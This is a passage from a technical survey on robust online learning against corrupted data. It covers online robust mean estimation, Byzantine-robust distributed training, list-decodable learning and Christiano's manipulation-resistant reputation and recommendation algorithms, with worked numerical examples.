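The experiments compared GAdaOFUL with the new method over 5,000 rounds, with ten features and 20 random actions per round, and averaged the results over ten runs. The adversary reversed the sign of the mean reward until it had used up a corruption budget of 100. With finite-variance noise, the two methods had similar regret, but the new one was several orders of magnitude faster. With infinite-variance noise, GAdaOFUL's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds even without corruption, while the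 new method's regret grew more slowly with or without corruption. The experiments tested only this simple attack.

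## Can a source's past reports be used to limit its influence?

The bandit algorithms of the previous section treat every reward as anonymous. But a learner often knows which sensor, customer or computer sent a report and can compare it with the same source's earlier reports. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* gives the example of a company that tests a series of new features on the same group of users. After each trial, the company must estimate the typical rating to decide whether to release the feature. Some accounts that take part in every trial may be fakes run by competitors.

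### Estimates that cannot be revised

In the formal model, n sensors each report d numbers per round, and the learner must estimate the true mean of these numbers before the next round begins. An adversary who sees all the honest readings, including future ones, controls a fraction ε of the sensors for all T rounds. The true mean may change completely from one round to the next. If the estimate in round t is off by distance eₜ, the total error is √(Σ eₜ²).

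An offline learner could wait until all T rounds are over, treat each sensor's record as one point with Td coordinates, and run the high-dimensional filter once. Its total error would be of order δ, the stability parameter (√ε for bounded variance, ε√log(1/ε) for subgaussian data), regardless of T. Without corruption, the online problem is no harder than the offline one, because the average of round t's readings doesn't depend on any other round. The filter, however, needs all the coordinates at once.

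The square of the total error is a form of clean regret. If the learner's loss is the squared distance between its estimate and a new honest reading, its expected loss exceeds the minimum by exactly eₜ². The comparator is harder to match than usual because it uses the true mean in every round.

### Why filtering each round separately fails

A learner who filters each round's readings afresh has an error of order δ in every round, and a total error of order δ√T over T rounds. Suppose the honest readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the 5% of sensors that are false report values from a bell curve centred on 1. The variance in any one round is about 1.05, so nothing looks wrong, but the average is off by 0.05. Over 10,000 rounds, the total error is 5.

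Starting each round with the weights from the previous round doesn't help. In this example, a filter that checks only the latest readings never lowers a weight, so the false sensors still have their full influence in round 10,000.

A filter can detect the false sensors from complete records. Along the direction that weights all t rounds equally, honest records have a variance of 1 and false ones lie about √t from the honest mean, so the total variance is 1 + 0.0475t. With a threshold of 2, the filter would start lowering weights in round 22, when the total error is only about 0.23.

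### The online filter

The efficient algorithm in *Online Robust Mean Estimation* gives every sensor an equal weight at the start and repeats three steps in each round:

1. Add each sensor's new readings to its record.
2. Run the filter on the complete records, starting from the previous round's weights, until no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, where λ is of order δ²/ε.
3. Publish the weighted average of the new readings.

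Because the weights never rise, a false sensor can't gain influence by reporting honestly for 1,000 rounds, but a faulty sensor also can't regain its weight after a repair.

The total error is of order δ log T. For T = 10,000, ln T is about 9, while √T is 100. With subgaussian readings and ε = 0.05, the clean regret is about 0.6 instead of 75, ignoring constants. The average regret per round goes to zero even though 5% of the sensors remain false. In online regression under Huber contamination, the average could only fall to order ε²σ², because the corruption occurred in random rounds and past data could not be used to tell which responses were false.

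The filter's offline guarantee is not enough to prove this. Under that guarantee, the weights after round t give estimates for rounds 1 to t with a combined error of order δ. All of that error could fall in round t, the one round whose estimate the learner is about to publish. Later weights might give a better estimate for round t, but the learner can't revise what it has already published. If the error fell this way in every round, the total error would again be δ√T.

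The proof therefore needs a lemma that bounds how much the estimates for past rounds can change. Suppose that between round t and some later round, the filter removes a share η of the weight. Recomputing the estimates for rounds 1 to t with the new weights would move them by a combined squared distance of at most order ηδ²/ε.

To see why, let D be the distance between the mean of the removed weight and the mean of the rest. In round t, the removed weight added about ηD² to the variance. The data had just passed the filter, and stability keeps the variance of the remaining data from being much below 1, so ηD² was at most of order δ²/ε. Removing the weight moves the mean by ηD. The square of this shift is η × ηD², which is at most of order ηδ²/ε.

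As in the offline problem, the filter removes at most about 2ε of the weight over the whole run, which limits how far the estimates for past rounds can move in total.

The rest of the proof is a recursion that repeatedly cuts the run in half. With eight rounds, it compares each published estimate with the one that the final weights would have given, and it changes the weights in stages:

- For round 1, it replaces the weights of round 1 with those of round 2, then round 4, then round 8.
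- For round 5, it replaces the weights of round 5 with those of round 6, then round 8.

The changes within one stage cover separate stretches of the run, so they remove a total weight of at most about 2ε. By the lemma, the combined squared change in that stage is at most of order δ², so each stage adds at most order δ to the total error. There are log₂ T stages, which is three for eight rounds and about 14 for 10,000. The final weights also have an error of order δ, so the total error is of order δ log T.

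This proof uses only two properties of the filter. The filter removes more false weight than honest weight, and it stops when the variance is small. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* shows that no proof using only these properties can eliminate the logarithm. In its counterexample, the false sensors form T small groups, and the filter removes one group after each round. A group with k rounds left, including the current one, reports √T/k. For T = 10,000, the last group to be removed reports 0.01 in the first round and 100 in the last. The total error is of order ε log T. The upper bound under the same assumption of bounded variance is √ε log T, so a gap remains in the dependence on ε. The real filter might also remove the groups sooner than in the counterexample.

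The number of sensors must grow with the number of rounds, because a complete record of T rounds with d readings each has Td coordinates. For subgaussian data, the filter needs about Td/ε² sensors, which is about four million for 10,000 rounds, one reading per round and ε = 0.05.

The guarantee also fails if honest sensors differ persistently. Suppose each sensor has a fixed calibration error, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across sensors. This raises the variance in a single round only from 1 to 1.01. But after 10,000 rounds, the variance along the direction that weights all rounds equally is 101, so the filter would start removing honest sensors. Users with differing interests, discussed in the next section, cause the same problem.

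### Removing the logarithm

*Online Robust Mean Estimation* also gives an algorithm whose error doesn't grow with T if honest reports are independent from round to round. In the simplest case, where every report is 0 or 1, the algorithm groups sensors with identical past reports, averages the new reports in each group, and publishes the median of these averages, weighted by group size.

In the following example, honest sensors report 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the 10% that are false always report 1.

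| Round | Groups by past reports | Group averages | Estimate | Error | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All sensors | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 2 | "1" (55%), "0" (45%) | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 3 | "1, 1" (32.5%), all others (67.5%) | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.031 |

From round 3 onwards, the false sensors belong to a group too small to affect the median. The total error stays at about 0.10 for any number of rounds. Averaging all the reports in every round would give a total error of 0.05√T after T rounds, or 5 after 10,000 rounds.

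The potential in the last column measures how concentrated the false sensors are. It is the sum, over all groups, of the group's share of all sensors times the square of the fraction of its sensors that are false. If the published median is off by e, groups that together contain at least half of all sensors are off by at least e. Honest reports don't depend on the past, so the honest average is nearly correct in every large group. The false sensors in the inaccurate groups must therefore have reported too many ones or too many zeros. When such a group splits, one of the two new groups has a higher fraction of false sensors than the other, and the potential rises by at least order e².

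The potential's maximum therefore bounds the total squared error. If the potential squared each group's false fraction, it could reach ε when the false sensors have groups to themselves, and the total error could be as large as √ε. The proof instead lets a group's contribution grow only linearly once its false fraction exceeds 10ε, which lowers the maximum to order ε² and the total error to order ε. The argument still works because groups above this threshold contain at most a tenth of all sensors, too few to determine the median.

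For bell-curve data, the algorithm records only whether each reading lies above a threshold near the mean. The share above the threshold determines the mean, and the error is again of order ε. For other distributions, the algorithm uses many thresholds and reconstructs the mean from the estimated shares. The error is then of order ε√log(1/ε) for subgaussian data and ε^(1−1/q) for data with a bounded q-th moment, where q is at least 4. These rates are the same as in the offline problem.

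The number of groups can double every round, and each group needs enough honest sensors for an accurate average. The algorithm therefore needs at least 2ᵀ sensors, which is about a billion for 30 rounds. If the d readings within a round are correlated, the exponent grows to order Td².

Researchers don't know whether any algorithm can achieve an error independent of T with a number of sensors that grows only polynomially, even for bell-curve data with variance 1 in every direction and unlimited computing time. If the covariance is unknown, the best possible online error is an open question even with unlimited sensors.

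### When every source is sometimes wrong

The online filter works because the same sensors are corrupted in every round. *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (Yao and Sundaram, 2022) studies a network in which every agent receives its own stream of readings, and an adversary corrupts up to a fraction ε of each stream. Singling out bad agents doesn't help in this setting, since all of them may be equally unreliable. But every uncorrupted reading comes from the same distribution, so each agent can use its past data to judge which new values are plausible.

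Each agent uses its first t₀ readings to set an upper and a lower threshold. It then moves any later reading outside this range to the nearest threshold and keeps a running average. After the initial phase, this takes a constant amount of memory. The agents also average their estimates with those of their neighbours. For a variance of σ² and ε below 1/16, an agent's error without help from its neighbours eventually falls to at most about

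24σ√(4ε + 6 log(4/p)/t₀)

with probability 1 − p. For ε = 0.01, p = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, this is about 5σ, so the bound is useful for its order, √ε, more than for its size. A version that keeps updating the thresholds avoids errors from a poor start, but its memory grows with t and its bound, σ/(2√ε), gets worse as ε falls. Neither result gives regret that grows more slowly than T. An error of order √ε in every round adds up to √(εT).

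Malicious agents can also switch between honest and false behaviour. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025) lets each malicious agent vary its probability of attacking based on its own history and in coordination with others. Honest agents receive noisy information about how trustworthy each neighbour is, and the expected trust values of malicious agents must stay below a fixed limit. *Source Reliability Weighted Observer Design for Open Client Server Networks* (2026) assigns trust to sources rather than individual readings when estimating the state of a changing system. The reliable sources must together provide enough information to determine the state within a limited number of rounds.

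### Robust estimation in a single pass

Some streaming problems require only one estimate at the end but involve too much data to store. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gave the first efficient one-pass algorithm for robust mean estimation that needs little more memory than a single data point. In its setting, each point is a fresh draw from a distribution that the adversary has altered by at most ε in total variation distance, so there are no sources with past reports.

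The ordinary filter goes over the same points many times, so it has to store them. The streaming version stores the filtering rules instead. A simple rule consists of a direction and a cut-off. The algorithm applies its existing rules to new points, then uses the filtered points to find the next rule. This cleans the distribution the points come from, rather than a fixed dataset. But the filter may need about d passes, and storing d rules with d numbers each would take d² memory. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore use a faster filter, related to the one that scores many directions at once, because it needs only a few rules.

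The algorithm's error is of the same order as that of offline methods, and its memory use grows roughly linearly with d, but it needs more data. For subgaussian data with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, it stores on the order of 10,000 numbers, compared with at least 100 million for earlier methods, but it reads about 10¹² points instead of 10⁸, leaving out logarithmic factors. It has no regret bound because it makes no decisions along the way.

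The same approach can help with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. For bell-curve data, the one-pass method can estimate the whole covariance matrix with about d² memory and d⁴/ε² points. The estimated variance in every direction then has a relative error of at most order ε log(1/ε), so the direction with the largest estimated variance captures nearly as much true variance as the best one. But the method finds this direction only after processing all the points. To have low regret, an online method would have to choose a direction before each point arrives.

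In online clustering, a point far from all existing clusters may be an outlier or the first member of a new cluster, and a learner that must classify it immediately can't use later points to decide which.

### Faulty machines in distributed training

Companies often train large models on many machines at once. In each round, every machine computes a gradient from its own sample of data, and a central server averages the gradients and updates the model. Researchers call a machine Byzantine if it may send anything, whether because of a fault or an attack.

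Replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean limits the damage in each round, but as with filtering each round separately, the faulty machines can still all add a small error in the same direction, hidden within the noise of the gradients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that this attack defeats every method that ignores which machine sent which gradient in earlier rounds. If the noise has variance σ² and the objective is strongly convex with curvature μ, the final loss can exceed the minimum by order εσ²/μ, however long training lasts.

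Their remedy is momentum. Each machine sends a running average of its gradients,

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁,

and the server combines these averages with a robust method. With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds, so the noise in honest messages falls by a factor of about ten. A constant false push doesn't shrink, which makes it easier to detect. With suitable settings, the average squared gradient falls to zero at a rate of σ√((1/n + ε)/T), where n is the number of machines.

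Momentum also uses history, but unlike the online filter, it assigns no trust to machines. It works because the true gradient changes slowly between rounds. The online filter can handle a true mean that jumps arbitrarily, but it must store every sensor's complete record.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that some robust methods fail even without an attack. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits when half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Median-based methods treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers, much as the filter treated small populations in the genetic data. As a result, they learned only the two most common digits and reached at most 75% accuracy. A method that limits each message's distance from the previous round's result avoided this problem. In further tests with 25 machines, five or 11 of them faulty, momentum generally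 improved every robust method.

All this assumes that the same machines remain faulty. If the faulty group can change in every round, past reports don't help and the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, consider cases in between, such as machines that fail for a while and then recover. Long memory hurts there, because a repaired machine's running average still contains its old errors. Momentum relies on about √T rounds of history, while their method, DynaBRO, needs only about log T on average. For T = 10,000, that is 100 rounds compared with about nine, ignoring constants.

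DynaBRO usually takes small samples but occasionally very large ones. In each round it draws a number J, which equals j with probability 2⁻ʲ. Writing gʲ for the robust combination of the machines' gradients when each machine averages 2ʲ samples, it uses the estimate

g⁰ + 2ᴶ(gᴶ − gᴶ⁻¹),

leaving out the second term if 2ᴶ exceeds T. The factor 2ᴶ cancels the probability of drawing J, so the differences add up on average to the estimate from the largest permitted sample. The faulty machines have little noise to hide in when samples are that large, yet the expected cost per round is only of order log T. An extra check guards against machines that change their behaviour while a large sample is in progress. If the faulty group changes in at most about √T rounds, DynaBRO nearly matches the best known rate for a fixed group. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the number of changes. This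 result requires the noise in each gradient to be bounded, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues only require a finite variance.

The guarantees for momentum and DynaBRO concern how close training gets to a good model, not regret. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bounds regret, measured by the average loss of the honest participants. If all honest losses are independent draws from one distribution and the expected loss is strongly convex, momentum with a robust method gives regret of order √T or log T, depending on the step size. Without momentum, regret can grow in proportion to T even under these conditions.

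If the honest participants' losses differ persistently, regret grows in proportion to T with or without momentum. In an example from Dong and colleagues, one honest participant always has the loss ½(w − σ)² and the other ½(w + σ)², so the best choice for the two together is w = 0. A faulty participant copies the first, so the median settles at σ, which adds ½σ² to the regret each round.

No other algorithm can avoid this problem. The reports would look the same if the second participant were the faulty one, and then the best choice would be w = σ. Whatever the learner does, its regret is at least σ²T/8 in one of the two cases. The learner can't use past reports to tell the cases apart, because all three participants have been perfectly consistent.

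In experiments with 30 participants, five of them faulty, momentum greatly reduced regret on a regression task when all the honest data came from one distribution. Momentum sometimes increased regret when the participants' data came from three distributions.

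## Can honest users be protected when most users are dishonest?

No single estimate is safe when half or more of the reports are false. A learner can get around this limit by returning several answers, one of which is right, or by relying partly on each user's own reports when it chooses for that user. Below, α = 1 − ε is the fraction of points or users that are honest.

### A short list of answers

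Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study datasets of n points in which αn are independent draws from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. They consider two goals:

- In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and others introduced in 2008, the learner returns a short list of answers, and at least one of them must be accurate.
- In semi-verified learning, the learner returns a single answer but also receives a few verified points that certainly come from the right distribution. For example, an expert might check a handful of crowdsourced answers.

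Suppose 30 of 100 readings lie near 0, 30 near 50 and 30 near 100, while the other 10 are scattered. If we know only that α = 0.3, any of the three clusters could be the honest one, so the list must include all three. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) makes the same point about 1/α clusters of equal size.

A list of about 1/α answers is also long enough. Each answer on the list must have nearly αn points close to it. If the answers are far enough apart that no point counts towards two of them, 100 readings can form at most three groups of 30.

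A method for either goal can be used to achieve the other. Choosing between s candidates takes only about log s verified points, and in the example a single verified reading of 52 would be enough. Conversely, if a method needs v verified points, the learner can draw random groups of v points from the unverified data, run the method on each group as if it were verified, and list the results. With α = 0.3 and v = 2, 9% of the pairs are entirely honest, so it takes about 11 pairs on average to draw one. In general, the list has about (1/α)ᵛ entries.

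### Giving every point its own answer

The usual way to fit a model is to choose one w that minimises the total loss Σ fᵢ(w), where fᵢ is the loss on point i. For a mean, fᵢ(w) is the squared distance from w to the point. To limit the pull of extreme points, Charikar and colleagues give every point its own answer wᵢ and minimise

Σ cᵢ fᵢ(wᵢ) + λ tr Y, subject to wᵢwᵢᵀ ⪯ Y for every i.

The weights cᵢ all start at 1. The constraint keeps every wᵢ inside an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the matrix Y. The sum of the ellipsoid's squared half-axes is tr Y. False points can therefore influence the answers of honest points only by stretching the ellipsoid.

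The algorithm then looks for points that stretch the ellipsoid without support from other points. For each point i, it finds the average of the fitted answers that best fits that point, with the average spread over at least αn/2 points. The score zᵢ is how much worse this average fits point i than wᵢ does. As in the filter for means, the algorithm multiplies each weight by 1 − zᵢ/zₘₐₓ, and it repeats the procedure until the ellipsoid is small.

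In the example, a single reading of 1,000 gets a high score because no average over 15 readings comes near it. Thirty false readings of 1,000 would keep their weight because any 15 of them average 1,000, so 1,000 would end up on the list.

When most points are false, taking more weight from the false points than from the honest ones isn't enough to protect the honest ones. Charikar and colleagues prove that honest points account for at most α/2 of the weight removed, where α is the fraction of points that are honest. For α = 0.1, that limit is 5%. The bound ensures that the honest points keep at least half their weight.

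The final ellipsoid contains a good answer, and tr Y is of order r²/α, where r is the radius of the set of allowed answers. For the whole set, a ball in d dimensions, it would be dr². With d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the unverified data narrow the search from 10,000 directions to on the order of ten. For some losses, including those used in linear classification, a single verified point can be enough to choose an answer. But the guarantee may be too weak to help. In one classification example, the bound on the excess loss is of order 1/√α, while always giving both labels equal probability has a loss of only 0.69.

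Producing a list requires strongly convex losses, such as squared distance. The algorithm groups the fitted answers into clusters and runs again on each cluster, halving the radius each time. If the honest points have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, one of the O(1/α) candidates on the list lies within order σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. For α = 0.1, this distance is about 5.5σ, ignoring constants, while a typical honest point in 10,000 dimensions is 100σ from the mean.

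### How accurate can the list be?

Charikar and colleagues left open whether the error must grow like √(1/α) or only like √log(1/α) as α falls. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) proves that √log(1/α) is the best possible order for bell-curve data with variance 1 in every direction. If the honest data have only a bounded q-th moment, for even q, the best order is α^(−1/q).

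The error can't be smaller because many different means may fit the same data. Suppose the whole dataset looks like a bell curve centred on 0. A fraction α of it could be draws from a bell curve whose centre is up to about √log(1/α) away in any direction, since the dataset has enough points there. In high dimensions there are many such centres, all far apart, so a short list can't include an estimate close to every one.

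A longer list can be more accurate, but the length needed rises steeply as the error shrinks. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), a list that guarantees an error of s may need exp(c log²(1/α)/s²) entries for some constant c, so halving the error raises this number to the fourth power.

Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a list-decodable version of the filter, called a "multi-filter". When it can't determine which part of the data contains the honest points, it can split the data into overlapping parts and continue with each.

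These methods can also separate mixtures, because each component can be treated as the honest data in turn. The method of Charikar and colleagues can tell clusters apart if their means differ by about σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors. For k clusters of equal size, this is σ√k, which matched the best efficient algorithms of the time, even though those assumed few or no false points. However, an adversary can put a false cluster next to a real one, and the algorithm may then split the real cluster in two.

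### Pooling reports without knowing whom to trust

A website that has to recommend one merchant to a customer can't reply with a list. The doctoral thesis *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) considers a marketplace where a bad merchant pays some users for good reviews. There are N users and M experts, and each expert is a rule for choosing a merchant. In each round the learner finds out which user is active, picks an expert, and then sees that user's reported losses for all the experts. Losses lie between −1 and 1.

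For a group of users H, the benchmark is the total loss of the best single expert in the rounds where a member of H is active:

OPT(H) = min over x of Σ ℓₜ(x), summed over rounds with uₜ in H.

The regret of H is the learner's total loss in those rounds minus OPT(H). If H is the set of honest users, this is the robust regret.

The learner doesn't know H, so Christiano proves a bound for every possible H at once. This also removes the need to define honesty, because H can be any set of users for whom the same expert works well, such as vegetarians looking for restaurants.

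If every user makes m decisions, the simplest algorithm has a regret per user of order

√(m(ε + (ln M)/N)),

where ε is the fraction of users outside H. In a large community this is about √(mε). With ε = 0.04 it is 1 over 25 decisions and 2 over 100, ignoring constants, so the regret per decision falls from 0.04 to 0.02. Users who learned only from their own experience would have a regret of about √(m ln M), which for 1,000 experts is 13 over 25 decisions and 26 over 100.

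It matters that the learner knows who sent each report. The Top-k filter doesn't use this information, and its overhead here would be of order εm per user, or 400 over 10,000 decisions, while √(mε) is only 20. As with a dishonest minority of sensors, the overhead is lower because the same sources stay dishonest.

### Deciding when an expert should sleep

The algorithm builds on sleeping experts, a variant of the expert problem in which each expert gives advice only in the rounds when it is awake. The learner has to do nearly as well as each expert over the rounds when that expert is awake. It can do this by running multiplicative weights on the awake experts and assigning the learner's loss to every sleeping expert, so the rounds an expert sleeps through don't affect how it compares with the learner.

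If every expert slept whenever a dishonest user was active, false reports would do no harm. Since H is unknown, the learner could create one copy of each expert for every subset of users, awake only for that subset. Because of the logarithm in the regret bound, regret would still be only about √m per user, but 100 users would require about 10³⁰ copies of each expert. An algebraic shortcut simulates all the copies, but it has to treat each user independently, so it can't use information about which users know each other.

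Christiano instead gives each expert x a second online learner, here called its gate. The gate outputs a number zₜ(x) between 0 and 1, which is how far x is awake for the active user. Let aₜ(x) be the learner's loss minus the loss of x, so that aₜ(x) is positive when x did better. The gate tries to maximise the sum of zₜ(x)aₜ(x), which means that x wakes up for the users whose reports favour it. Two regret bounds then protect H:

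- Being awake exactly for the users in H is one of the policies the gate competes with. The sum of zₜ(x)aₜ(x) is therefore at least the sum of aₜ(x) over the rounds of H, minus the gate's regret.
- No expert can beat the learner by much while awake, so the same sum is at most the regret of the sleeping-experts algorithm.

Together they show that x can beat the learner on the rounds of H by at most the sum of the two regrets. For the best x, the amount by which it beats the learner is the regret of H.

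The simplest gate keeps a separate score A for each user, which is the total by which x has beaten the learner in that user's past rounds. Apart from a small correction, it chooses the z between 0 and 1 that minimises

−zA + (1 − z)²/η.

The solution is z = 1 + ηA/2, clipped to the interval [0, 1]. Every user starts with z = 1, and x falls asleep for a user only after that user has reported many losses for it. The penalty is zero for users who stay included and at most 1/η for each user who is left out. The total regret is therefore of order ηT + (εN + ln M)/η, and choosing the best η gives the bound above.

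In the marketplace, the expert that always recommends the bad merchant soon falls asleep for honest customers who have tried that merchant. It stays awake for the paid reviewers, so the learner may keep recommending the bad merchant to them, but this does not harm H. New customers have no record, so their recommendations depend on weights built from everyone's reports.

### When honest users are a minority

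Nothing in these arguments requires an honest majority, but the total regret of order N√(mε) falls on fewer people when only αN users are honest. Christiano's thesis has another gate that suits this case better. It starts with a prior probability θ that a user belongs to H and updates that probability with multiplicative weights. Setting θ = α in its bound gives a regret per honest user of order

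√(m h(α)/α), where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α),

if the community is large. The table compares the two gates over 100 decisions per user, without constants.

| Dishonest users | Gate with a penalty: √(mε)/α | Gate with a prior: √(m h(α)/α) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 14 | 12 |
| 90% | 95 | 18 |
| 99% | 995 | 24 |

The worst possible regret over 100 decisions is 200, so the penalty gate guarantees nothing when 99% of users are dishonest. The prior gate still guarantees a regret of at most 24, but that is barely better than the 26 that users would get by learning alone from 1,000 experts. With a million experts, the regret from learning alone would be 37.

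The prior gate's figure is close to the regret from choosing from a list. If each honest user were given 1/α = 100 candidate experts, one of them good, using multiplicative weights to find the good one would incur regret of about √(m ln 100), or 21. An honest user's own reports serve the same role as the verified data in semi-verified learning.

The guarantee covers every group at once, but one setting of the algorithm can't be ideal for all of them. With the penalty gate, the two main terms of the regret per user are ηm and ε/η. If η = 0.02, both terms are 2 when m = 100 and ε = 0.04. For a group that makes up half of the users, ε = 0.5 and ε/η is 25.

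### Learning from friendships

Fake accounts are cheap, but it is harder to make them friends of real people. Christiano uses this by adding a social graph in which, for simplicity, every user has F friends. Let ε_E be the share of all friendships that link a member of H to someone outside it. The regret per user is then of order

√(m(ε_E + (ln F)/F)),

leaving out the term for the number of experts. Suppose half of all accounts are fake, everyone has 200 friends, and one friendship in 1,000 links a real account to a fake one. Over 100 decisions the bound is about 1.7, compared with 7.1 without the graph. Almost all of the 1.7 comes from the term (ln F)/F. Some such term is unavoidable, because users may form separate circles of friends in which only one person is ever active, and then the friendships reveal nothing useful. Christiano knew of no reason why it couldn't be 1/F instead.

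To use the graph, the gate has to consider all users together. An exact method would keep a probability for each of the 2ᴺ subsets of users. Christiano keeps only the probabilities for pairs, such as the probability that Alice and Bob both belong to H. For 1,000 users, these fit in a matrix with four million entries.

Simple rules for each pair of users, such as requiring probabilities to add up to 1, aren't strict enough to make the matrix entries consistent. They would allow three users to be divided into two groups with every pair always separated. In reality, at most two of the three pairs can be separated, or 67% of pairs on average. Christiano therefore also requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which lowers the permitted share from 100% to 75%. This is a semidefinite relaxation, like the sum-of-squares method for regression but with products of two unknowns instead of four.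 Its solutions still may not match any real distribution over subsets, but the permitted set is small enough for low regret. Under the simple rules alone, the best possible regret per user would grow with the number of users.

The gate picks the matrix X that minimises its past losses plus a regularizer, a function that keeps its choices from jumping about. Multiplicative weights can be derived in the same way with entropy as the regularizer. A pairwise matrix may have no distribution over subsets whose entropy one could compute, but there are always bell-curve variables with these second moments, and their entropy depends on the logarithm of a determinant. This suggests the regularizer

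R(X) = −log det(I + 2X).

The log-determinant curves enough to keep the predictions stable, and its values span a range of at most 2N ln 2. An earlier method by Hazan and others used quantum entropy instead, and its regret per user grew with the size of the community. Using the log-determinant removes this dependence.

An extra term uses the graph to reward matrices that put friends in the same group. If few friendships cross the boundary of H, the matrix for H scores nearly as well on this term as any matrix can, and only the small difference adds to the learner's loss.

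Christiano calls the general problem online local learning. In each round the learner labels two objects and incurs a loss that depends on both labels. Its total loss is compared with that of the best fixed labelling. Later work by Awasthi and others shows that a substantially better bound would allow us to find hidden cliques smaller than about √N in a random graph, which known techniques cannot do.

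### When users report only on what they tried

A customer usually reviews only the merchant they bought from, which makes this a contextual bandit problem. For this version, Christiano proves a regret per user of about √(mSε), up to logarithmic factors, where S is at most the number of actions. The result is useful when there are many experts but few actions.

With many actions, pooling barely helps. Christiano's lower bound uses S actions and gives each user S/2 decisions. The first time a user tries an action, a coin flip decides whether the loss is 0 or 1, and repeating an action always gives a loss of 1. Each user can try at most half the actions, so there is some action that at least half the users never try. About half of those users would have had zero loss from it. If H is this last group, a single action has zero loss for all its members, yet the learner's average loss is at least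 about 1/2 per round.

Here H depends on the coin flips, which is allowed because the guarantee must cover every group. Awerbuch and Kleinberg earlier obtained better bounds for a similar problem by assuming that each action gives all honest users the same expected loss.

### Accepting or declining offers

Often the task is to judge many merchants or films rather than find the best one. In Christiano's version of collaborative filtering, each round pairs a user with a resource, and the learner accepts or declines the resource on the user's behalf. Declining has a loss of 0, and accepting has a loss between −1 and 1, which the learner sees only if it accepts. The benchmark for H is the best fixed set of resources for its members to accept.

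Minimising the total loss of all users would not protect H, because dishonest users can report large gains that offset the honest users' losses. Christiano's algorithm instead uses online local learning to propose changes to the current policy. For the current user and resource, it gives a probability J of switching to "accept" and a probability C of switching to "decline". The policy then accepts with probability

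q = J/(J + C).

With J = 0.3 and C = 0.1, q is 0.75. The proposed change gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75, so it gains nothing. By the regret bound, no fixed change could then have gained much. One such change is for members of H to accept only their ideal set of resources while everyone else carries on as before. Since this would have gained little, H must already be doing nearly as well as its benchmark.

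With N users and resources in total, the regret over T decisions is of order (NT²)^(1/3), and Christiano's lower bound is √(NT). When T = mN, these are m^(2/3) and √m per user or resource, or 100 and about 32 when m = 1,000. The lower bound uses coin flips, like the one for outliers in online convex optimization. A single user is offered every resource equally often, and each outcome is random. In hindsight, about half the resources look good by chance, and H consists of the user and those resources.

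*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014), an earlier version of this work, gives the loss per honest user as m^(2/3)/α, where m is the number of decisions and α is the fraction of users who are honest. When 10% of users are honest, the loss per decision falls below 1 only after 1,000 decisions.

The earlier version also covers dealings between users. Suppose Alice can give up 1 to do Bob a favour worth either 0 or 3 to him, and 1.50 on average. If Bob reports getting nothing, he may have been unlucky, he may be lying, or Alice may never have done the favour. The protocol gives each user a balance of "wealth" that records favours owed. It moves wealth between the two users until payoff plus the change in the logarithm of wealth is the same for both. The logarithm makes wealth more valuable as it runs out, so nobody's balance reaches zero and the protocol never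 blocks a favour between honest users for lack of funds. If half the users are honest, though, the guaranteed benefit becomes positive only after about 14,000 opportunities per user, ignoring constants.

### How the two approaches compare

The methods of Charikar et al. and Christiano both protect any group whose members are similar enough, whatever everyone else does. For Charikar et al., the group is a set of points with limited spread, and at least one of the candidates is guaranteed to be close to the group's true mean. Christiano assumes no distribution and allows tastes to change from round to round, but the guarantee is only relative to the best expert for the group. If no expert suits the group, its members may still do badly.

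Both algorithms make a separate decision for each point or user and use a positive semidefinite matrix to link these decisions. But the list-decodable algorithm removes outliers with the filter's weighting rule, and its proof depends on the covariance of the honest data, so it clearly belongs to robust statistics. Christiano's main tools are regret bounds, sleeping experts and semidefinite relaxations, which come from online learning and approximation algorithms. The gates only check whether a user's reports favour a given expert over the learner, and don't look for unusual reports.

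Christiano's thesis contains no experiments, and it listed several open problems in 2017:

- An efficient version of online local learning that sees only the loss of the labels it chose would allow contextual bandits to use the social graph. It would also improve the bound for collaborative filtering.
- If the same users face many learning problems, a learner should be able to work out once whom to trust and share the cost between the problems. The obvious method has a number of strategies that grows exponentially with the number of problems.
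- The thesis covers choices between experts and actions. Extending it to general convex losses is easy with unlimited computing time, but Christiano did not know how to do it efficiently.
- The filtering algorithm solves a semidefinite program in every round, which takes more than quadratic time in the number of users. Christiano hoped for a nearly linear method, perhaps based on random walks, and eventually for one that spreads the work over the users' own computers.
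- The bounds limit the damage per dishonest user, so an attacker with enough accounts can still do a lot of harm. Christiano suggested charging every user an entry fee and redistributing the money so that new dishonest accounts would pay for the damage they cause.

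## Do the guarantees carry over to reinforcement learning and human feedback?

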